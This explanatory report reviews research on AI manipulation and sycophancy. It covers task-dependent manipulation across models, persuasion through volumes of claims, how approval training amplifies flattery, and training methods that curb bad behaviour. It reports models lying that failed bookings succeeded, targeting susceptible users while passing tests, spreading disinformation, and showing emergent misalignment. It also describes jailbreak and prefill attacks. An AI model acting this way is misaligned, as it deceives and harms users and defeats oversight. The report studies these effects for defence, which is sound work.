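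The model's propensity to manipulate varied even within public policy. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic rose to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate and 22.3% for the model given only a goal. They attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated participants interact with the model. Tests with simulated users are cheap and common, but this result suggests that they poorly predict how often real users will encounter manipulative tactics.

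### Six models in six environments

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B across 13,590 scenarios in six environments. An appendix gives the API names of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 for two of these models, so it is uncertain which versions ran. No humans took part. The models bargained with copies of themselves, argued in front of AI jurors or answered a scripted buyer, and fixed rules scored the results.

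To see whether the same models were the most manipulative in every setting, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose four models rank first, second, third and fourth for manipulation in finance, and second, first, fourth and third in medicine. Each model has moved by one place, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

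Zaman and colleagues calculated the correlation between models' scores for each of the ten pairs among the first five environments. The average correlation was 0.055. Four were negative, and none was above 0.55. The model that scored highest in the debate scored lowest as a seller.

Each of these correlations is based on only six models, so moving just two of them in a ranking can change it greatly. If two environments ranked all six identically except that the first and last changed places, the correlation would fall from 1 to −0.43. A correlation based on six models has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so no pair of environments provides good evidence for or against a relationship. The average of the ten correlations is more informative. If the rankings were unrelated, the average would usually be within about 0.14 of zero, and it is 0.055. That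 is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency to manipulate, but it is compatible with a weak one.

The scores also measure different things. In the debate, a model's score is how far it moved the AI jurors, which is closer to skill than to propensity. In the Village Commons environment, the score is how many tokens a model kept instead of contributing to a shared pool. Keeping them is selfish, but it isn't manipulation if the model never promised to contribute. The correlation may be low partly because it compares persuasiveness, selfishness and lying. The ranking also uses the models' behaviour when they had explicit permission to manipulate, which few companies would knowingly give a public product.

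Some behavior did carry over between settings. Even when instructions forbade manipulation, Llama kept 42% of its tokens in Village Commons and, when sorting a manager's inbox, wrongly buried about a fifth of the messages on a particular topic. Claude buried almost none under any instructions. How a model responds to a prohibition may therefore be more consistent across settings than its overall rank.

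### How far an instruction to be honest carries

The same experiments tested a very simple safeguard, which was to instruct the model not to manipulate. In every environment, the researchers varied the instructions in five steps, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. In the bargaining task, the strictest version began "Honesty is required", and the most permissive described misstating a valuation as a legitimate tactic. The researchers also varied the incentive and the difficulty, meaning how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed. For the seller, the easiest case was a good product and the hardest was one with several severe flaws.

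The table gives the average size of each factor's effect across the six models. The effects are on a different scale in each environment, so only numbers in the same row can be compared directly. The last column divides the effect of the instruction by the largest effect in its row, which allows a rough comparison between rows.

| Environment | Behaviour scored | Instruction | Incentive | Difficulty | Instruction as share of largest effect |
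|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating what tokens are worth to it | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 | 45% |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false position | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 13% |
| Village Commons | Keeping tokens from the shared pool | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 | 100% |
| Sales | Giving misleading or false answers | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 | 30% |
| Committee | Overrating a favoured candidate | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 | 54% |
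| Inbox | Hiding messages on an unwelcome topic | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 100% |

The instruction was the strongest influence in two environments but had almost no effect in the debate. Its wording doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers tried three wordings of each instruction in bargaining and sales, the effects within each task varied by only about a fifth.

An instruction can have a small effect for different reasons. In the debate, the model had to argue the false side whatever its instructions said about honesty, so the instruction conflicted with the task. In sales, the effect was small partly because there was little manipulation to remove. Every model complied when told not to manipulate, and even with permission, Gemini gave misleading or false answers only 19% of the time. A company choosing a safeguard for a sales assistant should be much less worried by the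 30% in the table than a company that uses a model to defend a false position.

Zaman and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model misrepresents. Difficulty matters most in the debate, sales and committee tasks, where the model can gain by misstating facts. Instructions and incentives matter more in the other three, where it can gain by misstating what it will do or by acting manipulatively. This classification is debatable. Bargaining is in the second group, but a bargainer that values its tokens at 1 and claims to value them at 80 is misstating a present fact about itself.

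Difficulty was the dominant factor in 17 of the 18 combinations of a model and a fact-based environment, and in none of the 18 other combinations. But six models in the same environment face the same rules and scoring, so the 36 results are not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value was 0.106, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if the two groups didn't really differ. They write that the gap "survives" this test, which is generous for a result that misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

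The inbox task is better evidence because the researchers added it after noticing the pattern and recorded their predictions before running it. They predicted the instruction would have at least twice the effect of difficulty, and it had six times the effect. One correct prediction about one new environment makes the distinction worth testing further, but it is not yet enough to rely on when deciding which safeguards a product needs.

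The experiments cast doubt on measuring a model's tendency to manipulate, or the effect of an instruction, in one task and assuming it will be similar in another. They don't rule out a safeguard that works everywhere, because one change to training could still make every model less manipulative in every domain.

### Political persuasion by volume of facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the eight tactics may not be what changes people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk to language models about 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. One only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and others asked for techniques such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral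 values.

The most effective prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did "deep canvassing", in which campaigners usually listen to people and exchange personal experiences with them. Personalising the message added less than half a point. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional checkable claim in a conversation.

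The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the prompt asking for facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. This means it made nine or ten false claims per conversation instead of about two. For some open models, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies each time and sent the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

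The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI systems against people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and had an advantage on all ten policy issues. The researchers then limited an AI system to the length and speed of a human debater's messages. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points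 to zero. The limit also gave people longer to think between messages, which may also have contributed to the fall. But the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

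This study contains a rare case of efficacy carrying over from one task to another. AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points at changing political opinions, and in another experiment they beat canvassers from the same firm at raising money for Save the Children. Participants who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who'd had an unrelated chat, while those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. However, the model had a different prompt for fundraising, which told it to explain what a donation would achieve. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

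Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Donations showed no lasting effect after four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore a limited threat to someone's political views, but it could still affect a vote or a purchase the next day.

### Do fewer tactics mean less harm?

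The case for safeguards against shared mechanisms depends on people suffering less harm when a model uses fewer tactics. Google DeepMind's public policy results offer little support for this if harm means ending up with the belief the model promoted, because a model that used far fewer tactics was about as persuasive as one that used more. The extra psychological strategies in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues made just as little difference.

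But a change of belief isn't necessarily a harm. Suppose two people come to support cash payments for farmers, one because she read good evidence of corruption in the subsidy system and the other because a chatbot made him feel guilty. Both count the same on a measure of efficacy, although only the second has suffered process harm. Reducing the share of replies with tactics from 30% to 9% would expose people to far fewer guilt trips and invented dangers, even if their opinions changed just as much. For process harm, the premise is nearly true by definition, as long as the model doesn't start manipulating people in some other way.

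The most obvious other way to manipulate people is to make many one-sided or inaccurate claims. Akbulut and colleagues' eight tactics don't include simply stating false facts or leaving out contrary ones. A safeguard could therefore suppress all eight, and be scored a complete success, while leaving intact the method that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive.

Whether a stream of *true* claims is manipulative depends on why it persuades, and there are at least three possible explanations. Each claim may give people another reason to agree. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion, but the third exploits a mental shortcut, so it could count as manipulation even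 if every claim were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right.

The false claims are easier to classify because they leave people with false beliefs. If false and true claims are about equally persuasive, a safeguard that replaced the false ones with true ones might prevent real harm without changing how far opinions move. That safeguard would appear to fail a test that measured only opinion change, and a test that counted guilt trips would not detect its effect.

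But such a safeguard would need new facts for each domain. A fact-checker for UK politics is of little use to someone choosing a heart drug. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments covered political issues and a single charity, so it is uncertain how well a large number of claims would persuade that person.

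## Training for approval as a common cause

The same preference training shapes a chatbot's answers about money, health and politics, so it is the most obvious candidate for a shared cause of manipulation. If people reward the answers they like, training can teach a model to flatter and mislead them without anyone intending it.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that antibiotics will cure his cold, and the chatbot sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects him. During preference training, raters compare pairs of such answers. Although nobody has told them to reward agreement, they choose the agreeing answer in 55 of every 100 comparisons, perhaps because it seems kinder or because some of them share his belief.

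The reward model then learns to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the first answer's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Raters here prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55% of the time, so the agreeing answer scores ln(55/45), or about 0.20, higher.

Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. In it, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original probability multiplied by e^(βr). The answer's score is r, and β is the optimisation pressure, or how much training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If every agreeing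 answer has one score and every correction has another, the formula simplifies to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(β × gap in scores)

If the original model mistakenly agreed 30% of the time, the raters' slight preference for agreement raises this to 34% at a pressure of 1, 54% at a pressure of 5 and 76% at a pressure of 10.

The size of the change also depends on how uncertain the original model's answers were. Under light pressure, the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × gap, where p is the original rate of agreement. A model that agreed about antibiotics only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% at a pressure of 5, instead of 54%. Even if raters favoured agreement equally in every domain, training could produce much more sycophancy in the domains where the original model's answers were most uncertain.

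Shapira and colleagues also show that sycophancy doesn't always grow when raters favour agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and raters prefer these to a correction by 55 to 45. The tenth is dangerous, and raters prefer the correction by 95 to 5. The average gap in log-odds is then −0.11, and very light training makes the model agree slightly less often. But at a pressure of 5, agreement rises from 30% to 51%, because training has almost eliminated the dangerous answers and made the mild ones more common. Training can therefore remove the worst examples of a behaviour while making the behaviour more frequent overall.

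### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

According to Shapira and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Later evidence is mixed. Claude.ai users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average, but participants in Schwardmann's study didn't prefer a more sycophantic adviser.

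Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models pick up such a preference. They added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to quiz questions. In some versions, the user instead challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

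They then had a model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the effect of the same procedure depended on what the scores favoured.

It also means that on most prompts, these reward models pushed towards the correct answer. The proportion favouring agreement was similar across the sets of questions, so the problem isn't confined to one set. But these questions all had known answers, and the results don't show what a reward model would favour when it has less information to judge by, such as when someone asks whether she was right to shout at her sister.

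Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. For example, a user may believe that antibiotics cure colds, while an independent rater may know that they don't. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture, but it is a reason to be particularly wary of training on users' own ratings.

### What models learn from user ratings

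Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the model and repeated the process. They did this in four settings:

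- Therapy: users described a temptation, such as gambling, and gave high ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it for lottery money was "a clever one".
- Bookings: the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of wanting it.
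- Advice: users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave later replies higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Politics: the model learned to agree more strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Training for approval thus produced validation, lying and omission, depending on what the users would reward. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Gemma 2 models also became more harmful, including the largest, which is about three times the size of the Llama model.

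The model also learned which users to manipulate. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model gave these users harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible. When their notes differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to encourage people who liked red. When there was no difference at the start, the model had to rely on what users said during the conversation, and it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

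Such targeting can be hard to find. After the training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A test can miss the behaviour entirely if it averages over typical users or never includes the cue the model has learned.

These experiments show what can happen but not how often, as Williams and colleagues make clear. The researchers designed each setting to reward some form of bad behaviour. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and smoking doesn't reliably make people happier with their chatbot. The experiments also involved no real users. However, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which preference training taught models to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

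### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model was fawning, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI's changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

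A made-up example shows how adding a reasonable signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, and users' ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than corrections. With the primary signal alone, a pressure of 5 reduces agreement from 30% to 9%. When the two signals are added together, agreement scores 0.2 higher than corrections, and the same pressure raises agreement from 30% to 54%.

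OpenAI wrote that the model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Several behaviours therefore got worse at once, as they would if they shared a cause. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part". It published no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs-up signal, so we can't tell from this episode how much that signal contributed.

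OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that good ratings from trial users persuaded the company to release it. If users like being flattered, a company can't tell from their ratings whether a model flatters them too much.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

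A company may care more about whether people buy something than whether they approve of a message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions of the text, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

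The models were instructed to stay truthful, but after training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material. One post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

The table gives the percentage of messages that an automated judge flagged before and after training. The after-training figure is a range where the two training methods gave different results.

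| Trained for | Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9 → 1.3–1.4 | 2.3 → 2.4–2.6 |
| Votes | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9–30.0 | 23.0 → 24.5–25.0 |
| Votes | Disinformation | 5.7 → 7.0–7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Engagement | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.7–1.9 | 1.0 → 1.2–1.4 |
| Engagement | Disinformation | 1.7 → 4.0–4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5–6.6 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour got worse, but most of the increases were small. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

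El and Zou interpret the results as a tradeoff in which models become more competitive but less honest. Qwen's sales pitches don't fit this interpretation well. Training barely made them more successful (the model's win rate against its original version rose by about half a percentage point at most), yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%.

Training a model on its own writing could make it less careful whichever version the audience preferred, so the audience's choices may not be the only cause. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would have tested this, but El and Zou report comparisons only with the untrained models and between the two methods.

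Training made Llama's product descriptions more persuasive to real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy than the original model's. The test measured sales appeal, not honesty, so it doesn't show that misrepresentation caused the preference.

### Which tactics approval explains

Training for approval best explains flattery and validation, because people notice a compliment immediately and can reward it. It also explains lies and omissions when the rater can't check the answer. In the booking experiment, the model had no sales target and no instruction to lie, but users gave good ratings because they didn't know the booking had failed. If they had seen the error message, training on their ratings would probably have discouraged the lie.

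Training for approval does not explain pressure tactics well. Few people enjoy a guilt trip, so training on their immediate ratings should usually make guilt trips rarer. A reward for sales or time spent could have the opposite effect. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, pressure delayed people who were trying to leave. Training an app to maximise messages would reward that delay, whereas training it on ratings might not. These are predictions, because neither Williams and colleagues nor El and Zou scored guilt trips or false deadlines.

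Instructions are an alternative explanation for all these tactics. In the Google DeepMind experiments, telling the model to use manipulative tactics made them much more common, with no change to its training.

Models could also learn manipulation by imitating people. The text they first learn from includes advertisements, campaign speeches and letters meant to make relatives feel guilty. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from this text. In El and Zou's experiment, about a quarter of campaign statements were populist before the models were trained to win votes, and this training accounted for roughly a tenth or less of the final rate. The rest may not be imitation, because both models had already been through other training and were writing in a genre where such language is common.

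Sycophancy can also be a side effect of training for another quality. Ye and colleagues cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. A company might train a model this way for the sake of its brand, even if its raters had no preference for agreement.

These causes can work together. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces at least sometimes, so a model may first learn a tactic by imitation and then use it more often because it wins approval. An instruction may also prompt a model to use the same tactic when it otherwise rarely would. If so, rewarding manipulation less would make it less common by default, but the model could still produce it on request.

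### Testing for a common cause

If approval is a common cause, changing only the reward should change several tactics together in several domains. Williams and colleagues came closest to testing this. They changed what users rewarded, found three of the four main tactics, and then tested the trained models in settings they had not been trained in. Harmful behaviour carried over easily to new topics within a setting, and sometimes to a different setting. For example, the model trained to give advice learned to omit risks, and it also lied consistently about bookings.

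That result matters because training for one tactic produced a different tactic in a different domain. But it is one example, the researchers give no rate for it, and behaviour carried over between only some of the settings. The two settings also had a similar flaw, since users in both rewarded the model for hiding bad news. It is therefore less certain that a model trained to hide bad news would also start to use guilt trips.

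El and Zou's results are less consistent with a single cause. When they trained Llama for engagement, it encouraged unsafe behaviour more often but spread less disinformation. They also trained a separate copy of each model for each domain, so their experiment can't show whether training a model for sales would affect what it writes about politics.

A better test would train several copies of one model on the same conversations with different ratings. One copy would learn from the users' own ratings, another from independent raters, and a third from raters given all the relevant facts, including those the answer left out. A fourth would learn from random ratings, to measure the effect of the training itself. Researchers would then count flattery, lies, omissions and pressure in the copies' answers about finance, medicine and politics, at least one of which would be absent from the training.

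If all four tactics became rarer together when the ratings improved, training for approval would be a convincing common cause. If better-informed raters reduced lying but not flattery, the two would have different causes, namely raters' ignorance and their liking for praise. Correcting for that liking might work in every domain, but ignorance would be harder to correct because raters would need new facts for each domain.

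## Whether training against one behaviour reduces others

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model that had learned to leave out risks when giving advice also lied about bookings. If bad behaviour can spread between settings, good behaviour might too. For example, training a model not to flatter investors could make it more honest with patients. Several teams have shown that the effects of harmful training spread, but the evidence for corrective training is newer and more mixed.

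### How harmful training spreads

Ye and colleagues describe an early study, from 2024, in which Denison and colleagues trained models to seek approval through flattery in simple conversations. The models could then move on to more strategic ways of obtaining reward, and standard harmlessness training didn't reliably prevent this.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples of insecure computer code. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports.

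*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the effect reaches in a recent model with 120 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations that contained harmful advice from all three fields. With no countermeasure, it gave risky advice in 49% of its answers to new questions in those fields. It also misbehaved 41% of the time, on average, in six tests of other misconduct, including deception, power seeking and help with forbidden requests.

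These results leave little doubt that training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others. They are weaker evidence about manipulation, because the 41% is an average over many kinds of misconduct. Flattery was only a small part of one test, and it could have stayed the same while other behaviour got worse.

### Keeping bad behaviour in its place

One explanation for the spread is that a model trained on dangerous advice comes to behave like a generally harmful character. Inoculation prompting gives the model a different reason for the advice. During fine-tuning, developers add a system prompt that openly asks for the bad behaviour, such as one telling the model that it deliberately gives dangerous recommendations. The model learns to give them when the prompt asks for them, and most of the misbehaviour disappears when developers remove the prompt before release.

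However, the inoculation prompt can still trigger misbehaviour after training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, inoculated three models while fine-tuning them on reckless advice about extreme sports. The models almost never misbehaved on general questions without the prompt, but did so 29–40% of the time when the researchers put it back. Some paraphrases and indirect hints also triggered the misbehaviour.

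O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a stronger boundary by starting earlier, in midtraining, which comes between a model's first training on general text and its training as an assistant. They added a new token (a unit of text the model reads) to stand for a quarantine mode, and wrote documents about AI systems that misbehave in this mode and are safe outside it. In one document, an AI in quarantine mode suggests rest and ibuprofen to someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and a researcher notes that it would normally send this person to the emergency services. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt.

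The midtraining reduced risky advice from 49% to 21% and other misconduct from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same examples, such as replying in German or in Shakespearean prose. Documents about rogue AI systems or malicious users also reduced misconduct, although they didn't focus on risky advice, so the effect extended to a related kind of bad behaviour.

But O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary inoculation prompting worked better than their own method against risky advice and about as well against other misconduct, and it preserved the harmless habits better. Their method didn't work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning also brought back some misbehaviour, even without the special token.

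Both kinds of inoculation work by tying a behaviour to a context, and training could accidentally do the same to good behaviour. If a company trains a model to be honest using only a system prompt for a financial adviser, the model may learn to be honest only when giving financial advice. Neither study tested this, but the risk is a good reason to vary the prompts and subjects in any training against manipulation.

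### Answering alike in different contexts

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, but changes its answer when the user adds that he's fairly sure they do. His remark isn't evidence about antibiotics. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a prompt that includes such a remark (the wrapped prompt) as it does to the same prompt without the remark (the clean prompt).

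In bias-augmented consistency training, researchers record a model's answer to the clean prompt and train the model to give the same answer to the wrapped one. If the recorded answer is "no" and the model says "no" to the wrapped prompt with probability *p*, training reduces the loss −ln *p*, which is 0.92 when *p* is 0.4 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. For a longer answer, training applies the same calculation to each token in turn. Other versions compare some of the model's internal activations on the words that both prompts share.

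The method doesn't need anyone to supply the correct answer, so it could be useful in domains where lies and omissions are hard to check. It also resembles Klenk's test for manipulation. In the bank's case, the clean prompt would leave out the hidden sales instruction, and training would push the assistant to keep its warning about a two-year investment even when the instruction is present. Gautam and colleagues didn't test sales goals, so this is only a possible use.

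Consistency training can also preserve mistakes. If the model praises every essay without any prompting, its clean answer is already flattering, and the training will teach it to flatter more reliably. Gautam and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training reinforced existing bad behaviour.

Bias-augmented training can carry over very well to new content when the form of attack stays the same. Gautam and colleagues gave a model biographical facts about a person to get it to take on that person's identity. With the largest number of facts, the original model adopted the identities of harmful figures 93% of the time. After training on facts about one dictator, it never adopted the identity of any of 44 people, 43 of whom were absent from the training. Training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well, so the effect didn't depend on using a dictator.

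### From one threat to another

The researchers then trained copies of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, against one threat each and tested every copy on four threats. Sycophancy here means choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Frustration means replies that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. In a prefill attack, someone writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the model continues in the same direction.

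In the table, lower numbers are meant to be better. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model, frustration is scored from 0 to 10, and the prefill figure is how much the attack increases compliance.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy (matching activations) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
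| Against jailbreaks (matching answers) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration (matching answers) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training only on jailbreak data reduced sycophancy by 58% and also reduced frustration. Training against sycophancy made prefill attacks less effective. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the same correction works against some of these threats because each pressures the model with a confident but misleading context that it should learn to resist.

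The proposed explanation for the harmful side effects is that correcting one behaviour can push a model in the opposite direction from correcting another. A model trained against frustration learns to stay calm and keep engaging with the user, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. This would explain why the rate of successful jailbreaks rose from 0.49 to 0.87. Training against sycophancy also made frustration worse.

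The jailbreak result is unclear because the paper reports it in two incompatible ways. The main table gives 0.49 and 0.87 as the share of attacks that succeed, but an appendix gives them as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. If the appendix is right, training against frustration made the model much safer, and the clearest example of negative transfer is actually one of positive transfer.

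The fall in sycophancy after jailbreak training also needs cautious interpretation. The training didn't reduce jailbreaks, so the model can't simply have become better at resisting pressure. Training the same model on sycophancy data with the same method reduced its sycophancy by only about a third, less than training on jailbreak data did. This difference would be strange unless part of the effect came from additional training of any kind.

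The table can't rule this out because it includes no copy of the model trained on ordinary instructions. The frustration experiments did include one. In those, the model resisted a wrong suggestion on 65% of questions before the added training, 74% after ordinary training and 71% after training against frustration. Some of the gain from ordinary training came from learning to give a readable answer, but the result still shows that a general effect of training could easily be mistaken for transfer between threats.

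The table also has smaller problems. The 0.04 for sycophancy seems to be a raw rate, while the rest of its column gives ratios. The detailed results imply a ratio of about 0.15, which is still a large improvement. Each row also combines one threat with one method, so a difference between rows could come from the threat or the method.

Another result in the paper better supports the idea of opposed corrections. After the training against frustration, the model became 14 percentage points more likely to follow a misleading argument. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to engage politely with other points of view when it should have pushed back.

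Safeguards against different kinds of manipulation might help one another when the behaviours need the same correction. Flattering a writer about an essay and giving in to a mistaken patient need much the same correction, which is to judge the essay or the patient's claim on its merits. A companion app that should let people leave without pressure needs a different correction from a health chatbot that should urge a man with chest pain to get help. Training that discourages urgency could improve the app but make the health chatbot more dangerous.

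### From facts to feelings

Training a model to resist users' wrong answers can leave most of its tendency to echo their opinions. Gautam and colleagues trained five models to keep their activations consistent when a user suggested a wrong answer. Before training, the suggestion made the models choose that answer 29 percentage points more often on average, and training cut this to 1 point. On a separate test of whether models echo users' views on subjects such as politics and philosophy, agreement fell only from 90% to 80%. An unbiased model would score 50%, so training removed about a quarter of this form of sycophancy.

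The best-known example is GPT-5. When OpenAI launched the model in August 2025, it said it had made changes to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues point out that the model still did badly on the ELEPHANT benchmark. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for "social sycophancy", which it defines as excessive protection of the image that users want to have of themselves.

The benchmark covers four behaviours:

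- Validation: reassuring users that their feelings or point of view are justified.
- Indirectness: hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing: accepting the user's account of a situation without questioning its assumptions.
- Moral sycophancy: telling both people in a conflict that they did nothing wrong.

For the first three, another AI model decides whether each reply shows the behaviour. On general requests for advice and on forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be at fault, the score is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies. People validated the user in 22% of their replies to general requests, so GPT-5's score of 0.44 means it validated the user in 66%. For short statements that contain unfounded assumptions, the benchmark subtracts 50% instead of the human rate. The moral score is the share of 1,591 conflicts in which the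 model takes the side of whoever is asking.

| Behaviour and type of prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation, general advice | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Indirectness, general advice | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Framing, general advice | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Validation, user at fault | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Indirectness, user at fault | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Framing, user at fault | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Framing, unfounded assumptions | 0.34 | 0.45 |
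| Taking both sides of a conflict | 0.40 | 0.22 |

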